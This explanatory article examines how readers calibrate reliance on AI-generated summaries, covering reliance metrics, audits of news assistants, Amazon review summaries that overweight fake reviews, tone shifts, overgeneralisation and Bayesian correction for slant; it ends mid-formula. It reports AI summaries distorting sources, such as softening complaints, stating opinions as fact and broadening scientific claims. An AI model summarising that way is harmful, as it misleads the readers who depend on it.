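# How people calibrate their reliance on AI-generated summaries when the AI and the reader are both biased

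## What it means to rely on a summary the right amount

An AI summary is a language model's short version of longer material, such as a news article, a page of search results, a medical record or a few hundred customer reviews. Someone who reads the summary instead of the original has to decide how much of it to believe. The AI may consistently distort the original in one direction, and readers have their own biases, including beliefs about which way the AI leans. Depending on how these biases combine, a reader may trust the summary too much or too little.

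In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 72% of adults under 30 said they read them, compared with 38% of those aged 65 and over. Pew asked whether people ever read these summaries, so the figures do not show how often people read them or how much they believe them.

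In 2023 Amazon began testing AI-written summaries of product reviews. Suppose a shopper reads in one that buyers praise a camera's picture quality and fast autofocus, and orders the camera without reading any reviews. The source is the reviews, the reader is the shopper, and the producer is the AI system that wrote the summary, together with whoever trained, instructed or deployed it. Producer bias might be a tendency to soften complaints, which would suit a company that wants to sell cameras. Reader bias might be the shopper's existing fondness for the brand.

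### Trust and reliance

Trust is the reader's belief about how accurate the producer is, while reliance is a behaviour, namely how far a summary changes what the reader believes or does. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general and turn down one particular recommendation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists motives for reliance that are unrelated to trust, including saving time and reducing workload. For example, a shopper in a hurry may act on a summary without being willing to vouch for it.

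Trust questionnaires are a weak guide to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' answers on a trust questionnaire and how often they agreed with an AI's recommendation, which means the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement.

An experiment on Amazon's summaries found a similar gap. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then after reading either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and again after reading the other. They then ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, yet the summary changed their ratings more than the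 reviews did in about 27 to 28% of cases. The comparison was exploratory, and "helpful" is not quite the same as "influential", because reviews that confirm an opinion may be very helpful without changing a rating. Still, a summary can evidently influence people who don't consider it very helpful.

### Too much and too little

In the simplest case, an AI's output is either right or wrong, like an answer to whether the camera's battery lasts a full day, and the reader either follows it or doesn't. This gives four possible outcomes.

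| | Reader follows the AI | Reader does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Overreliance means shifting one's view towards a summary more than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means shifting it less than that. The simplest examples are accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

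The table can't separate influence from coincidence. If the shopper already believed that the battery lasts all day and the AI agrees, the case goes in the "follows" column even though the AI changed nothing. Experimenters therefore ask for a judgment, show the advice, and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used such a sequence. Ten of the 22 scored people roughly as the table does, and another ten used a narrower method from Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. A drawback of the sequence is that few people outside a laboratory commit to an opinion before they read a summary.

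### Measuring reliance

For judgments on a numerical scale the usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that the reader covers:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose the shopper guesses from the product page that 60% of buyers are satisfied, reads in the summary that the figure is 90%, and settles on 75%. The weight on the summary is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. Staying at 60% would score 0, adopting 90% would score 1, and dropping to 54% because the summary seems like advertising would score −0.2. The measure becomes unstable when the first guess is close to the advice. A reader who moves from 88% to 90% also scores 1, and the formula divides by zero for a reader who starts at 90%. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave an "enterprise"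 AI adviser an average weight of 0.38.

For yes-or-no answers, Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of shares:

share switching to correct advice = cases in which the reader switches to the AI's answer / cases in which the reader was wrong at first and the AI was right

share resisting wrong advice = cases in which the reader keeps the first answer / cases in which the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong

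Suppose a reader answers 20 questions about cameras before and after seeing an AI's answers. On 8 questions, the reader is wrong at first and the AI is right, and the reader switches to the AI's answer on 6 of them (75%). On 5, the reader is right at first and the AI is wrong, and the reader keeps the original answer on 4 of them (80%). On the other 7, the reader and the AI agree from the start, so those questions don't count toward either percentage.

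Discrimination is the ability to accept sound summaries and reject distorted ones. Telling it apart from a general readiness to accept requires both the share of sound summaries accepted and the share of distorted ones rejected. Someone who follows the AI three times in four regardless of its answer would accept 75% of sound summaries but reject only 25% of distorted ones. For such a reader the two shares always add up to 100%, so a sum above 100% indicates discrimination.

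A high rate of resistance to wrong advice may, on its own, reflect only reluctance to change one's mind. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them by design. When the advice contradicted their first judgment, participants who saw it without an explanation switched to it 29.59% of the time if it was correct and resisted it 71.87% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers took the first figure as a sign of severe underreliance and the second as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. But these participants also switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, nearly as often as to correct advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. Their accuracy was 55.50% before the advice and 53.94% after it.

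### Why summaries are harder to score

A summary rarely gives a single answer that a reader can accept or reject. The shopper may accept the sentence on autofocus, doubt the one on battery life and otherwise remember only that people like the camera. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that older measures assume a known correct answer and a clear moment of acceptance, and that long generated text often has neither. Of the common measures, they think only the weight of advice can be extended beyond discrete choices. But it requires a number for what the advice recommends, and most summaries don't contain one. In the Amazon experiment, Wang and colleagues got around this by classing each summary as positive or negative and recording how far ratings moved in that direction. This measures the size of the shift, but doesn't define how large a shift would count as fully accepting the summary.

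Checking each sentence of a summary against its source does not show whether the summary as a whole is fair. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles, found that the articles supported roughly 83% of the summaries' sentences. But the summaries were markedly less partisan and less negative than the articles, and expressed less anger and fear. Many people would welcome that change, but a reader who wanted to know how angry an article was could get the wrong idea from its summary, even if the article supported most of the summary's sentences.

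Omissions are even harder to notice. If the summary of camera reviews leaves out that several buyers had a shutter fail within a year, every remaining sentence can be true, so nothing in it would make the shopper suspicious. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested how well software can detect such gaps, using 80 pairs of summaries that differed in whether they kept one particular fact. The software could check the source, while the shopper has only the summary. The best existing checker tested rated the incomplete summary as more suspect 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own method, which alters the fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary then becomes, reached 76 to 83%, but fell to around 60% after a correction for sensitivity to mere changes of wording.

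Experts who review AI drafts also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same proportion of plain mistakes.

There is often no single correct summary to compare with, either. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared summaries by people and by AI systems, and one explained a verdict by saying they had been looking for an approach rather than for therapy. A colleague with the opposite need could reasonably have ranked the same summaries differently. A shopper who photographs birds and one who films weddings also need different information from the same reviews. Some summaries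 are plainly wrong for both shoppers, but otherwise, how much a summary omits depends partly on who is reading it.

### When a shift is too large

In the Amazon experiment, participants' attitudes to a product shifted by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale in the direction of the AI summary. This shows that the summaries influenced participants, but it isn't enough to show overreliance. The researchers had rewritten real summaries by hand to make them positive or negative, and there was no correct rating for a camera or a dog leash to compare participants' ratings with.

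Moving halfway towards a summary, a weight of 0.5, is too much if the summary rests on four reviews that the seller picked, but too little if it faithfully condenses two thousand reviews and the shopper's first guess came from a photograph. In the forecasting experiment, people moved an average of 38% of the way towards the AI's advice, and this made their forecasts more accurate on average in every block of trials. We can't tell from that average weight whether moving further would have helped more.

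We need a benchmark to say whether someone relies on a summary too much or too little. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging by outcomes: a person who relies on the AI and fails to reach their goal has overrelied. This suits tasks without a correct answer, but it makes the judgment depend partly on luck. A shopper who follows an excellent summary but happens to receive the only defective camera in the batch would count as having overrelied, even though they didn't misjudge the summary.

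*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, weighs it by the rules of probability and chooses the option with the best average outcome. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when the two disagree. Overreliance is a level above the ideal decision-maker's, and underreliance is a level below it. Any loss that the level of reliance doesn't explain comes from poor discrimination, which means following the AI in the wrong cases.

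Suppose a reader and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on six. If the available information is enough to tell which six, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI on only those and gets all ten right. A reader who always follows the AI gets six right and overrelies. Another reader follows the AI six times, as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but accepts four of its correct answers and two of its wrong ones. This reader also gets six right, and the errors come entirely from poor discrimination between the AI's correct and wrong answers. A warning that merely made this reader follow the AI less often would, on average, lead to more errors.

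If nothing distinguishes the good answers from the bad, the best policy is to follow the AI on all ten questions and accept four errors. The four-cell table would count each of those errors as overreliance, although no reader with the same information could expect to do better. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between random errors, which have no pattern to detect, and systematic ones, which people can learn to recognise. Producer bias is systematic by definition, so a reader who knows its direction and size may be able to correct for it, but one who is mistaken about either may correct in the wrong direction.

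## How AI summaries become slanted

The error in a summary is the gap between the impression it gives and the impression the source would give. It has two parts:

error = producer bias + random error

Suppose 70% of a camera's reviews are favourable, and an AI summarises them ten times. If the ten summaries suggest figures from 60% to 80%, with an average of 70%, the error is random. If they suggest figures from 75% to 95%, with an average of 85%, the AI has a bias of 15 percentage points. Averaging all ten would cancel out the random error but not the bias. A shopper who reads only one summary can't tell how much of either it contains.

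A bias can push different summaries in different directions. A system that softens both praise and complaints makes an excellent camera look worse and a terrible one look better. Its errors may average out to zero across many products, but anyone who knows about this tendency can predict which way it will distort a given set of reviews.

### Default, instructed and inherited slant

Latent slant is a system's default slant, which appears even when the user asks for a plain summary. It comes from the model's training or the design of the software around the model. Instructed slant appears when someone tells the model to favour a side, as a shop might by asking it to mention drawbacks only briefly. Inherited slant comes from a source that someone manipulated before the AI received it. If a seller bought half of the camera's reviews, even a faithful summary would mislead the shopper. That summary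 has no producer bias because it doesn't distort its source, but a system that gave the bought reviews extra weight would add some.

A shopper can't tell from a flattering summary which of these caused the slant. Outside researchers often can't either, since they rarely see the producer's instructions. But they can instruct an AI to write summaries with the slant they need, which makes instructed slant convenient for experiments on readers.

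### Choosing what to summarise

When the source is very large, a system may select part of it and summarise only that part. The slant of the result is then a sum:

total slant = (selected items − all items) + (summary − selected items)

Suppose 70% of all reviews are favourable, 78% of the selected reviews are, and the summary suggests 85%. Selection then contributes 8 percentage points of slant and summarising contributes 7. Someone who checked the summary against only the selected reviews would miss more than half of the slant.

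Researchers studied Weibo, a Chinese social media platform that publishes AI summaries of its users' posts. They compared the emotions in all the posts, in the posts that the AI had selected, and in the summaries. The selected posts were more positive than the full set, and the summaries were more positive still, so selection and summarization both added a positive slant. The summaries alone did not significantly shift the mood of later posts.

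News assistants also select their sources. *Revealed*, a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, examined which outlets four AI tools used to answer questions about the news. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the BBC in none. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, used the BBC for 52.5% of queries. IPPR attributes the differences partly to the Guardian's licensing agreement with ChatGPT's owner and the BBC's attempts to stop AI companies from using its content. Since the Guardian leans left and the Telegraph leans right, ChatGPT's selection could produce a political slant. But counting sources can't establish that it does, because an answer may take only undisputed facts from a partisan newspaper.

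### How fake reviews gain weight

Amazon's system for summarizing reviews gives some reviews more influence than others. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes the procedure. Software finds the themes that reviews mention most often, such as battery life, and classifies each mention as positive or negative. A small language model then turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the common themes have no influence.

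Fake reviews tend to list the same generic merits, whereas genuine buyers describe their own experiences. Suppose 20 of a camera's 100 reviews are fake, and all 20 praise the picture quality. Of the 80 genuine reviews, 20 mention picture quality, and half of those complain about it. Picture quality then has 30 favourable mentions out of 40, so the summary may report that buyers like the pictures, although the genuine buyers who mentioned them were evenly split.

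Zhai and Ching first examined archived reviews that earlier research had linked to sellers and reviewers who traded in fake reviews. The fake reviews averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the others, and were more similar to one another. When the researchers grouped reviews by theme, 50% of the fake ones fell into a common theme, compared with 42% of the authentic ones.

They then collected Amazon's own themes and summaries for 16,921 products in September 2025. They couldn't tell which reviews were fake, so they relied on two indicators. One was a poor grade from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews. The other was whether Amazon itself sold the product, because Amazon very rarely buys reviews. Products with poor grades had 74 mentions of Amazon's themes per 100 reviews, compared with 40 for other products.

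The summaries of products with poor grades were also about a tenth of a star more favourable than those of other third-party products with similar ratings in the same search results. Even this small difference could matter to a shopper comparing products, because half of all the products had average ratings between 4.3 and 4.6.

RateBud's grades depend partly on the text of the reviews, so a product with repetitive praise might get a poor grade even if nobody paid for its reviews. The comparison with products sold by Amazon avoids this problem and gave a similar result. Summaries for products sold by Amazon were about 0.07 stars less favourable than those for other products. This difference disappeared among products costing more than $100. That supports the researchers' explanation, because sellers usually refund the price to people who write fake reviews, so faking reviews of expensive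 products costs more. However, cheap and expensive products also differ in other ways.

After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, products with poor grades rose by around 20% in the sales rankings relative to others, while products sold by Amazon fell by around 10%. The summaries slant towards praise, which benefits sellers who use fake reviews. Zhai and Ching warn that making the current method more accurate would worsen the slant, because the method is designed to find common themes and fake reviews are full of them.

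### Changes of tone and attention to the opening

A model can also distort a single text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, each text separately. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, all of which are old or much smaller than today's leading systems.

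To measure tone, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases on average. To measure attention to the opening, they divided each source into thirds and scored each third's similarity to the summary. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third. This happened in 10.12% of cases.

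The two newest models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, generally did worse than the four older ones. In their replies to reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that these two changed the tone of 42 to 46% of the interviews, compared with 22 to 26% for the older models. The newer models also favoured the opening in 13 to 24% of summaries, compared with 4 to 8% for the older ones. So we can't assume this kind of distortion fades as models improve, although two fairly small models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

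The overall averages don't show whether summaries became more positive or more negative, but the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025) breaks down the changes for the four older models. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, occurring in 6 to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by Phi-3. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. For every model except Phi-3, the changes towards praise and towards criticism nearly cancelled out. The breakdown doesn't support the claim in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models lean positive. In interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, with changes to neutral somewhat more common. The audit of AI-powered browsers similarly found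 summaries less negative and less partisan than the articles.

A summary can receive a different sentiment label from the original review without distorting it. One review in the data praises a Samsung tablet, then complains about its storage and battery, and ends with the buyer returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentioned the merits, listed the complaints and included the return, and GPT-4o-mini labelled it negative. The study counts this as a change of tone, but the summary arguably conveys the buyer's verdict well. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the buyers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews, so some of the other changes may be labelling errors.

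One of the paper's peer reviewers also pointed out that it doesn't compare the models with human summarisers, who change tone and emphasis too. Alessa and colleagues accepted that they can't say whether the models are better or worse than people. They had also argued that a summary should not focus on one part of an interview, because every part is equally valid. The academic editor replied that if this were true, there would be no point in summarising. Focusing on the opening of a product review makes the product look better if the review begins with praise and worse if it begins with a complaint.

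### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a changed tone affects decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they recruited 70 people and chose products whose AI summaries had drastically changed the tone of the reviews, for example from negative to positive. Participants who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

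People were 32 percentage points more likely to buy after reading a summary (84% versus 52%), a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's phrase "32% more likely" misstates the percentage-point gap as a relative increase.

The experiment shows that a drastic change of tone can influence a decision. It doesn't show that AI summaries in general increase purchases by this much, because the researchers chose the most extreme changes, and only about 4% of the older models' review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The more common change, from positive to neutral, would presumably make people less willing to buy. According to ScienceBlog, participants were choosing between two manufacturers. If so, the 52% is close to what random choice would produce, and doesn't necessarily mean that half of them wanted a poorly reviewed product.

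The "60% hallucination rate" that news coverage sometimes pairs with the purchase result comes from a separate task, in which models judged whether news items from after their training were true or false, so it doesn't measure errors in summaries. One example of this pairing is Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, which describes the AI as hallucinating in answers about the products.

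### Eighteen attempts at correction

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to reduce these problems. Some changed the instructions, others changed how the model received the text, and others changed how it chose its words. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on product reviews.

| Method | Summaries with changed tone | Summaries favouring the opening |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5% | 7.0% |
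| Instruct the model to cover everything and keep the tone | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Summarise each third separately, then combine | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice during writing | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Shuffle the sentences before summarising | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |

The best result for tone was an improvement of 0.9 percentage points, or nine reviews in a thousand. It came from making negative words less likely, which could introduce a slant towards praise. All five methods increased the share of summaries that favoured the opening, even when the model summarised each third separately and gave each about the same space. This casts some doubt on how well the similarity score measures attention to the opening.

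Results also varied between models and tasks, and none of the 18 methods worked for all of them. The instruction to preserve tone made Llama-3-8B change the tone slightly more often in review summaries, but less often in interview summaries, where the rate fell from 21.9% to 21.0%. In the news task, asking models to state their confidence raised Phi-3's success rate on recent items from 8% to 29% but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 21% to 19%.

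### Claims that become broader or firmer

A summary can keep the topic and tone of its source and still strengthen the claim. Suppose a medical paper reports that a drug relieved headaches in most of 60 patients at one hospital. A summary stating that the drug relieves headaches turns a result about those patients into a claim about patients in general.

In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models for overgeneralisation. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the original texts, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people. Unlike attention to a text's opening, overgeneralisation slants summaries in a consistent direction, making findings seem to apply more widely than the evidence supports.

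A summary can also become slanted when an AI presents an opinion as a fact. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an answer in which Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. The source was an interview with a Czech politician. In another answer, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Each error favours whoever the source quoted. Across many articles, these errors might cancel out, unless the AI's sources quote one side more than the other.

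### Audits of news assistants

Those examples come from a large audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems, such as citations that didn't support a claim, were the most common (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The journalists found that 6% of answers significantly confused opinion with fact.

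We can't tell how much of the 45% was producer bias, because the journalists rated how serious each problem was, not which side it helped. A broken citation doesn't favour anyone, and a wrong death toll after an earthquake may be too high or too low.

The broadcasters were also judging how AI companies treated their work, and the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% depending on the broadcaster. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that this may have prompted Gemini to name broadcasters as sources without linking to them. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the other three assistants exceeded 24%.

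The assistants had improved since the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025. In the BBC's share of the tests, answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish research organisation later repeated the international audit and presented similar results in January 2026. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but that figure is for the products as they were in mid-2025.

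Other audits have found an error that leans more clearly in one direction. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories by handling context badly.

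## How an ideal reader would correct for slant

A reader who knew exactly how an AI slants its summaries could correct for the slant with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. Hardly anyone knows an AI's slant exactly, but the calculation shows what a perfect correction would look like and which mistakes matter most.

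### Correcting a verdict

Suppose half of all cameras are good and half are bad, and an AI reduces each camera's reviews to a positive or negative verdict. It gives a positive verdict to 90% of good cameras and 60% of bad ones. Among 100 good cameras and 100 bad ones, it gives 150 positive verdicts, 90 of them to good cameras. A shopper who starts out 50% sure that a camera is good should therefore be 90/150, or 60%, sure after a positive verdict. Only 10 of the 50 negative verdicts go to good cameras, so a negative verdict should lower the shopper's belief to 20%.

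For other starting beliefs, Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that a camera is good divided by the chance that it is bad:

new odds = old odds × (share of good cameras with this verdict / share of bad cameras with this verdict)

A positive verdict multiplies the odds by 90/60 = 1.5, and a negative one multiplies them by 10/40 = 0.25. A shopper who likes the brand and starts at odds of 4 (80%) should move to odds of 6 (about 86%) after a positive verdict and odds of 1 (50%) after a negative one.

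The table shows shoppers who all start at 50% but make different assumptions about the same AI. The last column shows the average squared gap, over all the cameras, between each shopper's belief and the truth (1 for a good camera, 0 for a bad one), so lower is better.

| Shopper's assumption | Belief after positive verdict | Belief after negative verdict | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
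| The true slant (positive for 90% of good and 60% of bad cameras) | 60% | 20% | 0.22 |
| No slant (right 80% of the time) | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| The opposite slant (positive for 40% of good and 10% of bad cameras) | 80% | 40% | 0.26 |
| The verdict is worthless | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The shopper who assumes no slant interprets negative verdicts correctly and makes errors only on positive ones. But three-quarters of the verdicts are positive, so this shopper is exactly as accurate as one who ignores the AI, though the tie is a coincidence of these numbers. The shopper who assumes the opposite slant is less accurate than either, because correcting in the wrong direction adds errors on negative verdicts too.

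These errors can change decisions. Someone who buys only when at least 70% sure that a camera is good would buy none of these cameras after correcting properly for slant. If they assumed no slant, they would buy every camera with a positive verdict, and 40% of those are bad.

General distrust is an imprecise correction for slant. Suppose a shopper assumes no slant but halves every shift out of caution, moving to 65% after a positive verdict and 35% after a negative one. The average squared error is then 0.2275, so this shopper gets three-quarters of the benefit of a perfect correction. But the shopper still overrelies on positive verdicts and now underrelies on negative ones. Changing the overall level of trust can't fix both errors, because the two verdicts need different corrections.

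### Reports against the slant

When an AI leans towards praise, its criticism deserves the most attention. If it never gave good cameras a negative verdict, a single negative verdict would prove that a camera was bad.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes a similar case about foreign policy, building on a 1985 model by Calvert. By making an unexpected recommendation, a biased adviser can warn a leader of a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser can't. This depends on how rarely the adviser goes against the bias by mistake. In the camera example, a negative verdict lowers the shopper's belief to 20% whether it comes from the slanted AI or from an even-handed one that is right 80% of the time. If the slanted AI gave negative verdicts to only 2% of good cameras but still to 40% of bad ones, its negative verdict would lower the belief to about 5%.

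Newspaper readers seem to make this kind of correction. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) studied 32,014 people surveyed around the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They estimated each newspaper's leaning from its owner and its readers' preferences, then compared readers' voting intentions before and after the newspaper endorsed a candidate. Nieman Lab (2008) reports that they gave The New York Times only a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush in 2000, so its endorsement of Al Gore gave readers little information. According to the Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), unsurprising endorsements changed the preferences of less than 1% of voters, while surprising ones changed those of up to 3%.

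That is the right direction, though we can't tell from the comparison whether readers discounted by the right amount. Many of them had also had years to learn which way their newspaper leaned. Few people have that much experience with an AI system, and a new version may lean differently.

### Correcting a number

Some summaries suggest a number, such as an average rating. We can then write:

report = truth + slant + noise

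Suppose buyers' true satisfaction with cameras averages 6 out of 10, with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the average, so a typical camera is about one point away. The AI adds 1 point of praise to every camera, plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The best estimate is:

estimate = average + weight × (report − expected slant − average)

weight = variance of truth / (variance of truth + variance of noise + variance of slant)

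The variance of slant measures how unsure the reader is about the slant. If a shopper knows the slant is exactly 1 point, this variance is zero and the weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the report is 8, the shopper subtracts the slant to get 7, then moves 80% of the way from 6 to 7, for an estimate of 6.8. The average squared error is 0.2, compared with 1 for someone who knows only the average for all cameras. The error would still be 0.2 if the AI added 3 points instead of 1, because the shopper would subtract 3.

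Forgetting to subtract the slant raises the average squared error to 0.84, which wastes most of the summary's value. Uncertainty about the slant also increases the error. Suppose the shopper expects a slant of 1 point, with a variance of 0.75. The weight on the summary falls to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5, the estimate becomes 6.5, and the average squared error rises to 0.5.

A known slant doesn't reduce accuracy here, but it did when the AI gave only verdicts. Even with a perfect correction, the slanted verdicts left an average squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.16 for an even-handed AI that is right 80% of the time. The difference arises because, as Knight and Chiang explain in their discussion of endorsements, a choice between two options reveals only that the evidence passed some threshold. The shopper can't subtract the slant from the word "positive" to find out how positive the reviews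 were.

A perfect correction can also look like stubbornness. If the report is 6.5 and the known slant is 1, the reviews suggest a rating of about 5.5, which is below average. The shopper should therefore move down from 6 to 5.6, even though the report is above 6. The weight of advice, which measures movement towards the report itself, would be −0.8. An experimenter who didn't account for the slant might conclude that the shopper had irrationally rejected the AI's advice.

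Averaging more summaries from the same AI removes only the noise, so it helps little when the AI's slant is uncertain. In this example, even an unlimited number of summaries would raise the weight from 0.5 to only about 0.57 (1/1.75).

### Well-informed or well-understood

A reader may therefore learn more from a less accurate source with a familiar slant. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, give the example of election polls: a pollster with well-known biases may be more useful than one with a larger sample and unknown biases. In their model, people combine information with their own prior view, or "perspective", to form an opinion. Someone who hears the opinion faces two sources of error:

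total variance = 1/expertise + 1/(expertise² × familiarity)

Expertise is the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the source's information, and familiarity is the precision of the listener's knowledge of the source's perspective. Expertise appears twice because well-informed people rely less on their prior views, so their perspectives distort their opinions less.

Suppose one source has an expertise of 4, which gives a variance of 1/4 = 0.25, and the listener's uncertainty about its perspective adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. A second source has an expertise of only 2.5, but the listener knows its perspective perfectly, so its total variance is 1/2.5 = 0.4 and it is the better choice. The formula doesn't include the distance between the source's perspective and the listener's.

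The listener also learns something about the source's perspective from each opinion, which makes the same source more attractive next time. Sethi and Yildiz show that people can become so attached to a few familiar sources that they stop consulting better-informed ones. In their model, everyone knows how expert each source is, whereas readers of AI summaries usually have to guess that too.

### Evidence the reader already has

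The camera calculations assume that the summary is new information. A shopper who has already read some of the reviews should give a summary of those reviews less weight, however accurate it is.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives the ideal weights for combining a person's evidence with an AI's when the two overlap. If both are equally well informed, the log odds from each get a weight of 1/(1 + overlap), where overlap ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose the shopper's own reading and the summary would each, alone, justify an 80% belief that the camera is good. Together they justify about 94% if they don't overlap, 86% if the overlap is 0.5, and only 80% if they rest on identical evidence. Someone who neglects the overlap gives the AI the same weight in all three cases, and becomes too confident when the summary repeats what they already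 know.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person who combines the evidence ideally always improves on the AI alone, but that a person who neglects the overlap makes the result worse once the AI is capable enough.

### Certainty about the wrong slant

More evidence normally corrects a mistaken belief, but it can entrench one when the reader is certain of a wrong estimate of the AI's slant. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, describes such a case, which we can adapt to cameras. Suppose an AI reports every week whether a camera's new reviews were favourable. A good camera gets favourable reviews in three weeks out of four, and a bad one in one week out of four. The AI reports favourable weeks correctly but also calls some unfavourable weeks favourable.

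The shopper is certain that the AI misreports half of the unfavourable weeks, and so expects favourable reports in 87.5% of weeks for a good camera and 62.5% for a bad one. If the camera is bad and the AI actually misreports 70% of unfavourable weeks, 77.5% of its reports will be favourable, which fits what the shopper expects from a good camera better than from a bad one. As the reports accumulate, the shopper becomes more and more certain that the bad camera is good. This happens whenever the true rate of misreporting exceeds about 69%.

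A shopper who treated every rate of misreporting as possible would avoid false certainty but couldn't tell whether the camera was good. Favourable reports in 77.5% of weeks could come from a bad camera and a 70% rate, or from a good camera and a 10% rate. Reading some of the original reviews would help distinguish the two.

### Updating with partial trust

Readers may also suspect that an AI is slanted without being sure. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe a reader who is told how a source works but only partly believes it. This reader applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of the stated process and a suspected one:

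perceived share = trust × stated share + (1 − trust) × suspected share

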